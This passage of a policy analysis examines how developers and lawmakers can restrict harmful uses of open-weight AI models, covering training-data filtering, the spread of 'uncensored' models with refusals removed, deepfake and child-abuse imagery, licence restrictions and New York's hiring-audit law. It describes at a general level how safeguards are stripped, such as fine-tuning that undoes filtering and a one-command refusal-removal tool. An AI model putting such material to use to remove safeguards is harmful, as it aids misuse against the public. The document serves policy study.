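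Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical documents out of the training data and, at regular intervals during training, briefly trained the model to become worse at predicting some of them. To predict medical text as well as an ordinary model, this model needed 20 times as much fine-tuning as a model trained with filtering alone, at about 1 billion parameters. That was still only 2.1 million tokens, or 0.01% of the original training. Every method they tested failed within the amount of fine-tuning they tried.

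These numbers are much smaller than the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but they do not show that the earlier filter was better. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted general medical text, an ability that may return well before the ability to answer specialised questions. The experiments also differed in model size and subject. Comparisons within each experiment are more reliable, and they consistently favour acting during training over trying to remove knowledge afterwards.

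### Why knowledge is easier to keep out than bad behaviour

Casper and colleagues observe that, across the research up to early 2026, filtering out an entire scientific or engineering field can create a lasting safeguard, while filtering out examples of a tendency, such as writing toxic comments or complying with harmful requests, does not. Bengio and colleagues similarly find that filtering may work better against complex harms, such as help with developing weapons, than against simple ones, such as offensive text.

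O'Brien and colleagues suggest an explanation. Scientific knowledge is precise, and a model learns it from a small share of its training documents, so deleting those documents leaves a gap in what the model knows. Insulting somebody requires no such knowledge, because a model can compose an insult from ordinary words and an understanding of how people argue, both of which it can still learn from the data after a filter has removed the insults.

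Removing bad examples from training data can be counterproductive. Some researchers have found that models trained on text with less toxicity are worse at recognising it, which makes it harder to train them to avoid it. Rathi and Radford did not find this problem with medicine. After they trained their models to refuse medical questions, the precisely filtered model refused about twice as often as the unfiltered one. They think this is because the model only had to distinguish familiar material from unfamiliar, whereas a toxic comment uses familiar words in a hostile way.

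This explanation fits the evidence, but O'Brien and colleagues present it as speculation. The papers that agree are also not fully independent, since O'Brien and Casper worked on both *Deep Ignorance* and the review that describes the pattern. Casper and colleagues also cite an exception, in which the effect of filtering out a narrow scientific topic did not last. A model that has learned the surrounding field may need very little to fill in the missing topic, so a developer might have to remove much more than the dangerous material and lose useful abilities as a result.

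This pattern suggests that filtering may help enforce function-level rules on weapons, where a restricted function depends on specialised knowledge. It offers little against discriminatory hiring, fraud or harassment, which mostly use ordinary skills for a bad purpose. Sexual images of real people are harder to classify. A developer can leave such images out of the training data, but these experiments used only text and protein sequences, so they don't show how long the resulting gap would last in an image model.

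According to Casper and colleagues, enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, no matter what the developer filters out. Anyone who has the weights can use the same kind of training that gave the model its abilities. The practical aim is therefore to make harmful changes take so much work that fewer people complete them.

### Why hacking is hard to separate from defence

Computer security depends on technical knowledge, which should make it suitable for filtering, but attackers and defenders need almost the same knowledge. To repair a flaw, a programmer must first find it and understand how someone could exploit it. Epoch AI's Firefox experiment used security fixes published by defenders as the starting point for attacks.

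A developer could delete every document about software flaws from the training data, but the model would then write less secure code and be less useful to the people who protect hospitals and power stations. It might still be able to attack those facilities, because much of hacking consists of reading code, forming a theory about how it fails, running a test and trying again, and a model learns those skills from ordinary programming. Few developers would give up coding ability, which Bengio and colleagues describe as highly valuable commercially but also open to misuse.

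OpenAI's study supports this view. Extra training in hacking brought only small gains, and Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the remaining failures to general weaknesses, such as managing time badly, misusing tools and abandoning promising approaches. If they are right, each improvement in a model's ability to finish long tasks would also make it better at hacking, even without training in hacking.

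Biology has some of the same overlap, since vaccine researchers need to understand dangerous viruses. But most users of a general model never ask about virology, so a developer can leave much of it out with only a modest loss of usefulness. Where attack and defence require the same ability, the useful distinction is who is asking and whether they have permission to test the system. A company that hosts a model can check at least some of this, but open weights work the same way for everyone who has them.

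### Real attackers and much larger models

These experiments all measured what competent researchers could do with prepared data and suitable computers, not how many people would try, how many would give up, or whether those who succeeded could cause harm. Answering questions about biology is very different from making a weapon, and Maiwald and colleagues state that their tests do not measure the ability to cause harm.

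Real attackers could do worse or better than the researchers. Someone without scientific training may not know which documents to collect or notice when the fine-tuned model is wrong. But an attacker may find a cheaper method that nobody has tested. Only one person needs to succeed because, as Tse and colleagues note, whoever makes a harmful version of an open model can pass the file to people who could never have made it. Thousands of models with weakened safeguards are already online, so attackers may be able to get one cheaply even if the first copy was expensive to make.

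Outsiders also cannot tell how many developers filter training data thoroughly, because developers may do more than they report. Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation of ten widely downloaded language models released in 2025. The developers of six reported selecting training data for safety, often in a few sentences, and none reported training the model to resist tampering. The review also covered image and video models chosen for their links to deepfakes, and the developers of only two of these reported selecting data for safety.

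Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the most capable open models, has more than 400 times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. If the cost of fine-tuning rose in proportion, a $50 attack would cost about $22,000. This estimate is rough, because many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, which lowers the cost, but coordinating the many machines needed to hold them raises it. Tse and colleagues expect well-resourced groups to account for most of the misuse risk from the largest open models, because few others can run and fine-tune them. Smaller models have much less of this protection because more people can run and fine-tune them.

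The experiments gave conflicting results on whether filtering becomes harder to undo as models grow. Among the protein models, the largest needed more fine-tuning to undo it than the smaller ones did, even as a share of the original training. In Rathi and Radford's language models, that share fell as the models grew. Glarou and Jaggi found that undoing an ordinary filter took slightly fewer tokens at 1 billion parameters than at 113 million, although each token required more computing power at the larger size.

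Larger models may also be able to make up for filtered training data in ways that small ones cannot. They are generally better at using documents they are given, and Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether a very capable model could work out dangerous knowledge from harmless training data. A filter could therefore remove more knowledge from a very large model than from a small one and still be easier to overcome. To test this, a developer would have to train a very large model twice, once with the unwanted material and once without it, and then try to restore the missing knowledge to the filtered model.

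## What people do with open models in practice

The experiments on tamper resistance measured what skilled researchers can do with open weights. Model-hosting sites have records of what many other people have already done with them, because an upload usually comes with a date, an account name, a description and a download count. Researchers have used these records to count models adapted to imitate real people or to stop refusing requests.

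### Image models of real people

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) looked for models that produce realistic pictures of a particular person. They began with a popular site for sharing image models, where uploaders can label a model "celebrity". They found 34,439 models with that label, which people had downloaded 14.9 million times between the site's launch in November 2022 and about the end of 2024. Some of the people these models imitate are hardly famous; one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

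About 80% of the models were small add-on files. According to uploaders' descriptions and online tutorials, making one can take as few as 20 photographs and 15 minutes on a powerful home computer. AlgorithmWatch wanted the EU's ban on undressing tools to take account of how much effort a modification requires. Making an add-on file takes little effort, and downloading somebody else's takes even less.

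Of the models labelled "celebrity", 14.5% also had the label "sexy", and fewer than 1% had "nude" or "nsfw". The share intended for sexual images is probably higher, because the site forbids sexual pictures of real people, which gives uploaders a reason to leave such labels off. It's impossible to tell from the labels how much higher the share is, or what pictures people make with the models. For ethical reasons, Hawkins and colleagues did not run any of them.

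Their finding that 96% of deepfake models target women comes from a separate, smaller sample. They took 15,349 variants of two popular families of open image models from the same site and from Hugging Face, leaving out those with few downloads, and read the names and descriptions. They judged that 2,083 imitated an identifiable person, and 2,008 of those imitated women.

On the image-sharing site, 18% of the variants in this sample imitated a real person, compared with 4% on Hugging Face. The comparison is rough because the sample includes only add-on files from the first site, and most deepfake models there take that form. Still, it suggests that people use the same models differently on the two sites, perhaps because the sites attract different users and have different rules.

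These results support the premise that adapting an open model to a new use is fast and cheap. They can't show whether a ban works, because the counts end in December 2024, before the British and European bans on tools for making fake intimate images.

### Chatbots that no longer refuse

In *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), the AI security company 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for language models whose safeguards somebody had deliberately removed. It found 3,471 such models published between January 2024 and early March 2026, along with 8,164 compressed copies, or about 2.4 per model. Compression stores each weight less precisely, which makes the file smaller and lets the model run on an ordinary computer.

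The supply of models with their refusals removed grew much faster after November 2025, when a free tool made it possible to remove them with a single command. People had been publishing about 89 originals a month, and over the next four and a half months they published about 338 a month. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that by May 2026 Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models altered by one method of removing refusals, up from about 600 in 2024.

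Most of these models do what their uploaders promise. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 altered models and five unaltered ones. The altered models complied at least partly with 80% of the requests on average, and the unaltered ones with 19%. But a model that complies with a request for dangerous instructions may still give instructions that don't work, especially if its developer filtered the subject out of the training data.

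The growth in these models is evidence that a developer can't restrict an open model's functions by training it to refuse. It is much weaker evidence that people ignore function-level rules, because none of the laws described so far contains a general ban on removing a chatbot's refusals.

### Why the counts differ

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) found 11,598 language models without safeguards on Hugging Face by July 2025, more than three times the number of originals that 10a Labs found eight months later. Most of the difference comes from how the two studies treated copies.

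| Study | End of search | What the total includes | Total | Compressed copies within it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | Models without safeguards, including some that never had any | 11,598 | 8,647 |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Models whose names, labels or descriptions suggest that somebody removed the safeguards | 8,608 | About half |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Originals, copies, merged models and harmful training datasets | 12,360 | 8,164 |

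Without the compressed copies, the total from Lin and colleagues falls to 2,951, close to the 3,471 originals. With copies and related files, the total from 10a Labs rises to 12,360, close to 11,598.

The remaining differences partly offset each other. Lin and colleagues went back to March 2022, while 10a Labs started in January 2024 but included the months of fastest growth. Lin and colleagues also counted models that needed no tampering because their developers never trained them to refuse. The most popular model in their collection, with about 20 million downloads, was one of these. Including it makes sense in a study of what criminals can obtain, but it isn't evidence of how often people remove safeguards.

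The researchers also classified the models differently. Lin and colleagues trained software to infer a model's status from its description and the models and datasets it came from. They tested 84 of the models it identified and confirmed that all 84 lacked safeguards. 10a Labs had an AI model sort the search results once, with no human check, and did not measure how often it was wrong, so its totals are less certain than their precision suggests. Many of the same models appear in all three studies, so adding the totals would count them more than once.

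### A small share of a very large collection

Hugging Face held 1.86 million models when Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) surveyed it for *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*. The 11,598 models that Lin and colleagues found would be about 0.6% of that. The most downloaded of the 1.86 million was a detector of sexual images, which websites may use to moderate what people post.

Downloads give a similar impression. Sokhansanj counted 43.1 million downloads of models with weakened or missing safeguards, while a single popular model with its safeguards intact had 38.4 million. Download counts also don't measure how many people use a model or how much harm results. A person who rents a new machine may have to download the same model again, and copies shared between friends aren't counted.

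The 0.6% figure probably understates how easy it is to find a capable chatbot without safeguards, because the full collection includes many models that aren't chatbots. A small share is also not very reassuring where a single user could cause a catastrophe.

### Who makes the copies

More than a thousand accounts have published at least one original model with its safeguards removed, and 61% of them published only one. Copying is much more concentrated. According to 10a Labs, three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies. Sokhansanj found that 20 accounts supplied 86% of the downloads in his study.

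Because this activity is concentrated, a government that wanted fewer people to use these models could deal with Hugging Face and a few busy accounts instead of finding every person who had altered a model. But removing a file from its original page does little once others have copied it. One of the three accounts and its models disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs collected its data. 10a Labs reports that copies of the account's 936 files remain elsewhere but doesn't say how many. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the models in their study were also available on at least one of five other hosting sites. Laufer and colleagues report that modified models sometimes carry looser licence terms than the originals.

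Removing the three largest copiers would also leave a large supply. They made 4,205 of the 8,164 compressed copies, and the other 3,959 average more than one per original, although some originals have many copies and others have none. Other people could take over their work, because the software for compressing models is public. According to the NPR article that Michigan Public carried, the creator of one tool for removing refusals is working to keep the tool available even if hosts take down the models people make with it.

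Making the models harder to find could still reduce their use. 10a Labs compared the supply of altered models with the number of new applications that programmers built on them. New applications began increasing quickly in mid-2025, months before the surge in new models and at about the time a service for installing models with one command became widely used. That service appears in the instructions for 43% of the applications, and a single family of models powers 30% of them. The timing suggests that many programmers use whatever is convenient, though it doesn't prove that easier installation caused the growth. Such programmers might not look for a replacement if the convenient version disappeared, although a determined criminal presumably would.

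Companies that run models for customers could also restrict access, as long as users depend on those companies. In October 2025 Sokhansanj found only one model without safeguards among the 529 on a large service that gives programmers access to many companies' models. But 10a Labs describes a company that paid a developer to make such a model and sells access to it at published prices. Other people have since made 73 copies of that model. A law could easily bind this company, but it would have to define what the company may not sell, because people also want models without refusals for lawful purposes, such as the cybersecurity research and police simulations of terrorist attacks that Michigan Public mentions.

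### What people build with them

10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, that use or recommend a language model without safeguards. It classified 411 (25%) as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous, meaning they could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. General chatbots were the largest group, at 37%. Cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs made up 16% each, and nine applications were dedicated to generating malicious software.

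Lin and colleagues reached a very different result a year earlier. Two security professionals read the code and instructions of 229 such applications on GitHub and classified only 14, or 6%, as malicious. They thought most had benign purposes. The malicious share may have grown since then, but the definitions also differ. All 14 were for sexual stories or role-play, some of which may be legal, whereas 10a Labs counted tools for hacking and fraud, along with content that specifically exploits the lack of safeguards. A hacking tool can look the same whether its user is a thief or a tester hired by the network's owner.

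The evidence from public code could therefore overstate or understate malicious use. Some of the "malicious" applications may have lawful users, and some of the "ambiguous" ones may mostly serve criminals. Many are also obscure. The 1,643 applications averaged about seven stars each, which GitHub users give to projects they like. A criminal with a working fraud tool has little reason to publish it. Lin and colleagues found 32 posts on three underground forums about models without safeguards, including advice on building tools at home.

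They also identified 52 websites that ran such models for the public. Of these, 37 offered sexual role-play and ten offered help with hacking or writing malicious code. One role-play service had more than 14,000 active users and charged $19.99 to $99.99 a month for its paid tiers. Journalists had reported that it offered role-play prompts involving child sexual abuse, and its operator had begun removing them. A business like this is much easier to regulate than a private user.

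Direct evidence about private use is scarce because the models run on people's own computers. Michigan Public describes a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack. Anecdotes like this don't show how common such use is, or whether the person learned anything from the model that they couldn't have found with a search engine.

### Child abuse images

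The clearest evidence of harm comes from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse images online and works to get them removed. *Harm without limits* (2026) reports that IWF analysts identified 8,029 AI-made images and videos in 2025 that realistically showed child sexual abuse. Of these, 3,443 were videos, compared with 13 in 2024.

The number of still images has kept growing. The IWF found 6,310 in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in the whole of 2025, according to Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*. (The total of 8,029 also includes videos, so it is not the right figure for comparison.)

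These figures count only the material the IWF found. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* explains that the charity's video total depends partly on where its analysts look and what the public reports. The charity also can't see files that offenders keep offline or exchange through encrypted networks. A change in where analysts looked could explain part of the rise from 13 videos to 3,443, but seems unlikely to explain all of it. The IWF notes that open video models became much more widely available in 2025.

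AI-made images still account for a small share of reported child sexual abuse imagery. The IWF received 491 reports containing realistic AI-made abuse images in 2025, up from 193 the year before, according to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). It confirmed 312,030 reports of abuse images of all kinds that year, according to The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026). That makes the AI reports about one in 635, although a single report can contain many images. The AI-made images still harm real victims, because offenders have trained models on photographs of children whose abuse is already well known to IWF analysts, then used the models to make new and sometimes more extreme images of them.

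The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) calls open models "the tool of choice" for offenders who make child sexual abuse material, because the models run offline and nobody moderates the requests. On the dark-web forums its analysts monitor, offenders warn one another that hosted services might keep records and identify them, and some forums ban people who use such services. In December 2025 the analysts found 202 models on a single forum. Some produced likenesses of known victims, child actors or young athletes.

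The IWF doesn't say what proportion of the images came from open models, and offenders can strip out the hidden information that would reveal it. The forums also attract people who care especially about anonymity, so offenders there may be more likely than others to avoid hosted services. Even so, the adaptability argument is strongest here, because these offenders chose open models that nobody could monitor and were already committing serious crimes. The UK's new possession offence would let police charge someone who keeps one of the 202 files, but they would have to find that person first.

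Part of the supply is easier for authorities and hosting sites to restrict. The IWF reports that some people advertise AI-made abuse images for sale on the ordinary web, and that a single application can now produce them with very little skill from the user. Someone who depends on such an application could lose access if the authorities shut it down. Hosting sites can also block models made to produce these images. Hawkins and colleagues found no models designed for photorealistic images of children on either site they studied, and the image-sharing site said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models meant for making abuse material. Those measures can't delete files on a hidden forum, but they make a curious person less likely to come across such a model.

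## Whether use restrictions in licences survive

Developers can also restrict uses through their licences. Meta released the weights of Llama 2 in July 2023 on condition that people did not use them for a long list of purposes, including harassment, discrimination and warfare. Such a list works much like a law against particular uses, except that a company chooses the forbidden uses and has to find and sue anyone who ignores them.

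### How a licence forbids a use

A licence permits someone to do what the owner of a work could otherwise prevent, such as copying a program. The owner can attach conditions, and software companies have long used them to confine a program to internal use or to certain countries. In *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2022), first circulated in 2020, Contractor, McDuff and colleagues argued that AI developers should use similar conditions to forbid harmful uses. If someone broke the conditions, the developer could sue for breach of contract or intellectual property infringement. Contractor and colleagues hoped that licences would complement slower government regulation, but warned that developers must be prepared to enforce the terms themselves.

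These licences became known as responsible AI licences. The "open" versions let people use, change and share a model freely as long as they pass the restrictions on. Someone who fine-tunes a model under such a licence and uploads the result must attach the same list of forbidden uses, and so must the next person who modifies that version. In principle, the restrictions apply to everyone who later receives the model, including people the developer has never heard of.

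*On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) compares seven such licences and finds 22 kinds of restriction. Almost all the licences cover discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law, but only some cover medicine or the military. None of the restrictions bans hiring software outright, but the software firm in Lyon would break most of the licences if its tool rejected applicants because of their race. McDuff and colleagues argue that a licence can also address a particular model's weaknesses, which are hard to cover in general legislation. For example, a translation model that makes frequent mistakes may be fine for entertainment but dangerous for medical documents.

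Some developers publish an acceptable use policy, which may or may not be part of the licence. Meta's policy is part of the Llama licence. Alibaba's usage policy for its Qwen models is a separate document, and the models come with ordinary open-source licences.

### Why open-source licences leave no room

Under the Open Source Initiative's rules, an open-source licence cannot discriminate against a field of activity, so it can't include a term such as "not for weapons". In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) use Apache 2.0, one of the most common open-source licences, to explain the difficulty. Apache 2.0 gives everyone broad rights to use, change and redistribute the work. It lists all the conditions for redistribution, none of which concerns purpose, and it doesn't require users to accept anything.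 A developer that publishes a model under Apache 2.0 but separately bans military use is trying to withdraw part of the permission the licence gives. Chae and colleagues think the licence will often override the ban.

A developer that wants binding restrictions therefore needs a custom licence, which may cost it the EU AI Act's exemption for open-source models. Some developers have changed their minds about whether restrictions are worthwhile. Stable Diffusion moved from a restrictive licence to an open-source one and back again. DeepSeek restricted the uses of its V3 model but later released R1 under the MIT licence, which has no such limits.

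### How many models carry restrictions

Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026. They found an acceptable use policy for 106 (21.2%), while 307 (61.4%) had permissive licences, which allow almost any use.

The first figure excludes Qwen's 96 models because neither their licences nor their model cards (the descriptions published with the weights) mention Alibaba's policy. Including them would raise the share to about 40%. Excluding them makes sense for judging whether the restrictions bind anyone, since a user can hardly agree to a policy that the download page doesn't mention. The higher figure is better for judging how many developers want to discourage certain uses.

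The number of models on Hugging Face with restrictive licences has grown, but their share of licensed models has fallen. McDuff and colleagues counted 41,700 models with responsible AI licences in January 2024, or 24.0% of all licensed models. Some of the same researchers repeated the count a year later. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) put the share at 12.1% of nearly 650,000 licensed models, or about 79,000, against 61.5% for open-source licences. The paper describes this as increasing adoption, which is true of the number of models but not of the share. The two counts may have classified some licences differently, but that is unlikely to explain why the share halved.

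### What happens when people build on the models

Restrictions can reach later users only if the people in between pass them on. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether people do this. They collected licence information for 1.6 million models, then searched public code on GitHub for the 9,112 models with more than 20 "likes". They excluded projects that mentioned a model but didn't load it, which left about 136,000 projects using 6,999 models.

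They then compared each model's licence with the licence of the software built on it. Under the rules they used, 35.5% of the 362,424 pairs were incompatible. Most of these conflicts (84.9%) involved a model with use restrictions and software under a permissive licence. When the model had use restrictions, the software had a licence of the same category in 0.4% of cases. For models whose licences forbid commercial use, the figure was 6.7%.

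These figures depend heavily on what counts as dropping a restriction. Jewitt and colleagues assumed that software using a restricted model must include the model's original terms, even if the programmer's own code has a different licence. Under two older sets of compatibility rules, which were not designed for AI licences, only 1.1% and 3.2% of the pairs conflicted. Their own figure would fall from 35.5% to about 5% if it excluded one pattern, the use of restricted models in permissively licensed software.

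Their assumption is reasonable for a project that distributes a copy of the weights. But many programs contain only an instruction to download the model from Hugging Face. A programmer can put that code under the MIT licence without claiming that MIT covers the model too, and anyone who runs the program still gets the weights from a page that may show the original terms. In a preliminary check, Jewitt and colleagues found that 81.5% of projects using hosted models also had permissive licences, which don't cancel the terms that OpenAI or Google sets for its customers. Programmers seem to choose a permissive licence for their own code out of habit, whatever model it uses.

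The audit shows that many people who receive the software may never learn that its use is restricted. It can't show how often people do what the licences forbid, because it compared only licences. Even a clear breach of the licence does not prove that anyone used the model for a forbidden purpose. A programmer who builds a recipe app on Llama and forgets to include Meta's terms has broken the licence without harming anybody, and a program for stalking people could include the terms in full.

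A second audit suggests that carelessness explains much of this. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, examined models with permissive licences, which require little more than keeping the licence text and copyright notice. Of 4,077 such models, 95.8% did not include the full licence text. Even when a model had complete paperwork, only 5.75% of the applications built on it kept the notice. Keeping a notice takes little effort and doesn't limit what anyone can do with the model, so people who leave it out are probably not trying to escape an obligation. The same may be true of many who leave out use restrictions.

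People who publish modified models, as opposed to software, change the licence less often than these figures might suggest. Laufer and colleagues compared 320,065 fine-tuned models with the models they came from and found a different licence in 15% of cases. The changes were mostly from the restrictive terms of Llama, Google's Gemma and the responsible AI licences to permissive licences or ones that require people to share their modifications. Gemma's terms require anyone who passes on a modified version to include a copy of the agreement, yet people who changed that licence most often chose Apache 2.0 or MIT. The researchers infer that the appeal of openness outweighs the fear of being sued.

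Many of the original models in the other 85% of cases had permissive licences with no use restrictions to lose, so 85% is not the rate at which restrictions survive.

### Whether a developer could win in court

Henderson and Lemley (2024) argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that if Meta sued someone in the United States for using Llama to run a harassment campaign, the company would struggle to win.

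Open-source licences normally rely on copyright. Anyone who breaks the conditions loses permission to copy the work, and the owner can sue for infringement. But American copyright protects what human authors create, and nobody writes a model's weights. Developers choose the training data and methods, and an automated process then sets the weights, which are billions of numbers. Ordinary software also ends up as numbers that only a machine can read, but a person wrote the original code. Henderson and Lemley add that copyright doesn't protect purely functional things, and weights may be purely functional. Copyright probably does protect the program that runs the model, but users can easily replace that program.

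A developer could instead argue that the weights contain training material whose copyright it owns. Henderson and Lemley doubt that any developer would try this, because authors and newspapers are suing AI companies on the theory that models contain copies of their work.

Without copyright, the developer would have to rely on contract, which binds only people who agreed to it. Meta makes users click to accept its terms on the official download page, and an American court would probably treat that as agreement. However, people regularly upload copies elsewhere with the terms changed or missing, and someone who downloads one of those copies has not agreed to Meta's terms. If the harassers in the example used such a copy of Llama, Meta might have a claim against the uploader but probably not against the harassers.

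Federal law could also defeat the contract claim. Congress deliberately left some things free for everyone to copy, and some American courts won't enforce contracts that take this freedom away. Others enforce nearly all such contracts. Henderson and Lemley expect bans on harmful uses to be more likely to survive this challenge than bans on building a competing model. A term against impersonating people, for instance, concerns privacy and deception more than copying.

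The developer must also find the violation, but it can't see what people do with downloaded weights. Even if it learns of a violation, it may not want to sue, because many AI companies trained their models on web pages whose terms forbade it, and arguing that such terms are binding could help the people suing them. In March 2023 Meta sent legal demands to have unofficial copies of its first Llama model removed from the web, but gave up as the copies spread and people began to contest the demands. By late 2024 Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce a ban on harmful uses. Stable Diffusion's terms were an obvious candidate for enforcement, since many people had used the model to make sexual images of others without their consent, but San Francisco's city attorney, rather than the model's developer, sued the operators of websites offering such images.

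No court had settled these questions when Henderson and Lemley wrote, and they accept that some narrow terms might be enforceable against people who clicked to accept them. They also think unenforceable terms can be useful, which is the lawful-actor reply applied to private rules. A large company may obey such terms to avoid an expensive lawsuit, and research suggests that people feel bound by contracts even when they are not legally bound.

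The drawback is that careful people may obey terms that ought not to bind them. Llama 3.2's terms forbid users to remove its safety measures and make no exception for research. They therefore apply both to people who publish "uncensored" versions and to a university laboratory testing how easily the measures can be removed, though the laboratory is more likely to comply.

Henderson and Lemley conclude that legislatures should restrict harmful conduct directly. A law against making sexual images of people without their consent applies to everyone in the country, no matter where they got the model or whether anyone owns the weights. Legislators also have to defend their choices in public, whereas a company can forbid whatever it likes. The main exception is speech, because the US constitution prevents the government from banning much hate speech, while a licence might be able to forbid it.

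California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, requires developers of generative AI to build in the ability to add a hidden label identifying output as AI-made. Their contracts must require licensees to keep that ability. If a developer learns that a licensee has removed it, the developer must revoke the licence within 96 hours. Henderson and Lemley doubt that this will achieve much if the licence is unenforceable. But the Act also requires the licensee to stop using the system once the licence is revoked. A court could presumably enforce that requirement without deciding whether weights have copyright, but someone would still have to notice that the label was missing.

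### Llama and the Chinese military

In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some from institutes under the military's Academy of Military Science, had used an early Llama model to build a tool called ChatBIT. They had described it in a paper that June. They fine-tuned the model on about 100,000 records of military dialogue so it could help process intelligence and answer questions. They didn't say whether anyone had put it into service.

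Meta's policy prohibited military use, and the company told Reuters that any use by the Chinese military was unauthorised. It could do little more, because the researchers would have kept their copy even if an American court had ruled in Meta's favour. Had they not published a paper, Meta might never have known about the project.

Within days Meta announced an exception to the ban that the Chinese researchers had ignored, allowing US defence and national security agencies and their contractors to use Llama. The need for an exception suggests that the ban did matter to American contractors, who have lawyers and a reputation to protect. If so, it had restrained the military users Meta was willing to supply but not the ones it objected to. The episode also shows that a company can quickly rewrite its own rules without a vote or public consultation.

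### Standard licences and better tracking

Supporters of use restrictions accept many of these problems but think developers can reduce them. In a 2024 paper, McDuff and colleagues argued for standard wording, because a user comparing dozens of slightly different licences may misunderstand them or not read them. One developer they interviewed had avoided modifying an existing licence for this reason. They proposed an online tool that builds a licence from common clauses, some compulsory and others optional. People used it to create more than 300 licences in the 14 months after its launch in March 2024.

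Standard terms would mostly help people who want to comply. A firm's lawyer could learn one set of restrictions and recognise it on every model the firm uses, as lawyers already do with Apache 2.0. Software could also check whether a project had passed the terms on, which would address the carelessness found in the audits. Chae and colleagues want developers to go further and write licences specifically for open-weight models, with the acceptable use policy built in. That would remove the conflict between the licence and the policy, but it would not create copyright in the weights or bind someone who never saw the terms.

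Detecting forbidden uses is harder. McDuff and colleagues concede in their 2025 paper that tools for this are "severely lacking", and warn that without them people will become cynical about the licences. They suggest public forums for reporting violations, hidden marks in a model's output, and "fingerprints" that reveal which model a product contains. The last two would help a developer prove that a suspicious service runs on its model, if the marks survive fine-tuning.

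However, identifying a model does not show what it is being used for. A fingerprint might show that the supermarket's shortlisting tool contains Llama, but that alone would break no rule. To show that the tool discriminates against older applicants, someone would need records of who applied, how the tool ranked them and whom the supermarket hired. A regulator with legal powers can demand those records, but a developer whose model the supermarket obtained through two other companies usually can't.

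## Whether firms and platforms obey function rules

A public authority can demand hiring records that a model's developer will never see, but this helps only if firms obey the law or the authority checks on them. New York City has the longest experience with such a law. Its Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was the first anywhere to require bias audits of commercial hiring software.

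### What New York requires

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless the tool has had an independent bias audit within the past year. Employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and explains these requirements in *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*.

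The auditor works out an impact ratio for each sex and ethnic group. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 male applicants and 42 of 100 female applicants. The women's impact ratio is their success rate divided by that of the most successful group:

0.42 / 0.50 = 0.84.

Under the four-fifths rule, US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool unless another law prohibits it.

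According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, weighs it more heavily than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a different conclusion. Two supermarkets could therefore buy the same shortlisting tool from the vendor in the Lyon example, and only one might need an audit. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, both would be using a high-risk tool.

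### Why a missing audit may be lawful

In the autumn of 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for audits and notices as a job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Wright and colleagues (2024) checked the students' findings and reported in *Null Compliance* that 18 of 391 employers had published an audit and 13 had published a notice to candidates. Of the 267 employers with vacancies in New York at the time, 14 had published an audit, or about 5%.

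The other 95% were not necessarily breaking the law. Some may not use automated hiring tools at all, and others may use one but give its scores too little weight for the law to apply. An employer can also lawfully notify candidates by email or post, and the students would not have seen those notices.

Other explanations are less innocent. An employer may not know about the law, may still be looking for an auditor while it uses the tool, may have decided to withhold a bad result, or may have posted the audit in an obscure part of its website. All these employers look the same from the outside, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Researchers can count the firms that visibly comply but can't tell how many of the rest are breaking the law.

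They also asked employers directly, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. Some were probably right, but each employer judges this for itself, and the law gives outsiders no formal way to challenge the decision. One employer said it used such tools elsewhere but had avoided them for New York jobs in order to comply. This is evidence for the lawful-actor reply that would not show up in a count of published audits.

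There is also some evidence of deliberate disobedience. In a companion study, several auditors told interviewers that clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to publish the result. The auditors also said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule, which sets a minimum impact ratio of 0.8. Yet only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below that threshold. The most likely explanation is that employers with bad results tend not to publish them.

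An employer may save money by not publishing its ratios. The maximum penalty is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single violation. If the chance of a fine were one in a hundred (an invented figure), a year of not publishing would cost an employer $5,475 on average. Publishing a low ratio could help rejected applicants win a discrimination case that costs the employer far more.

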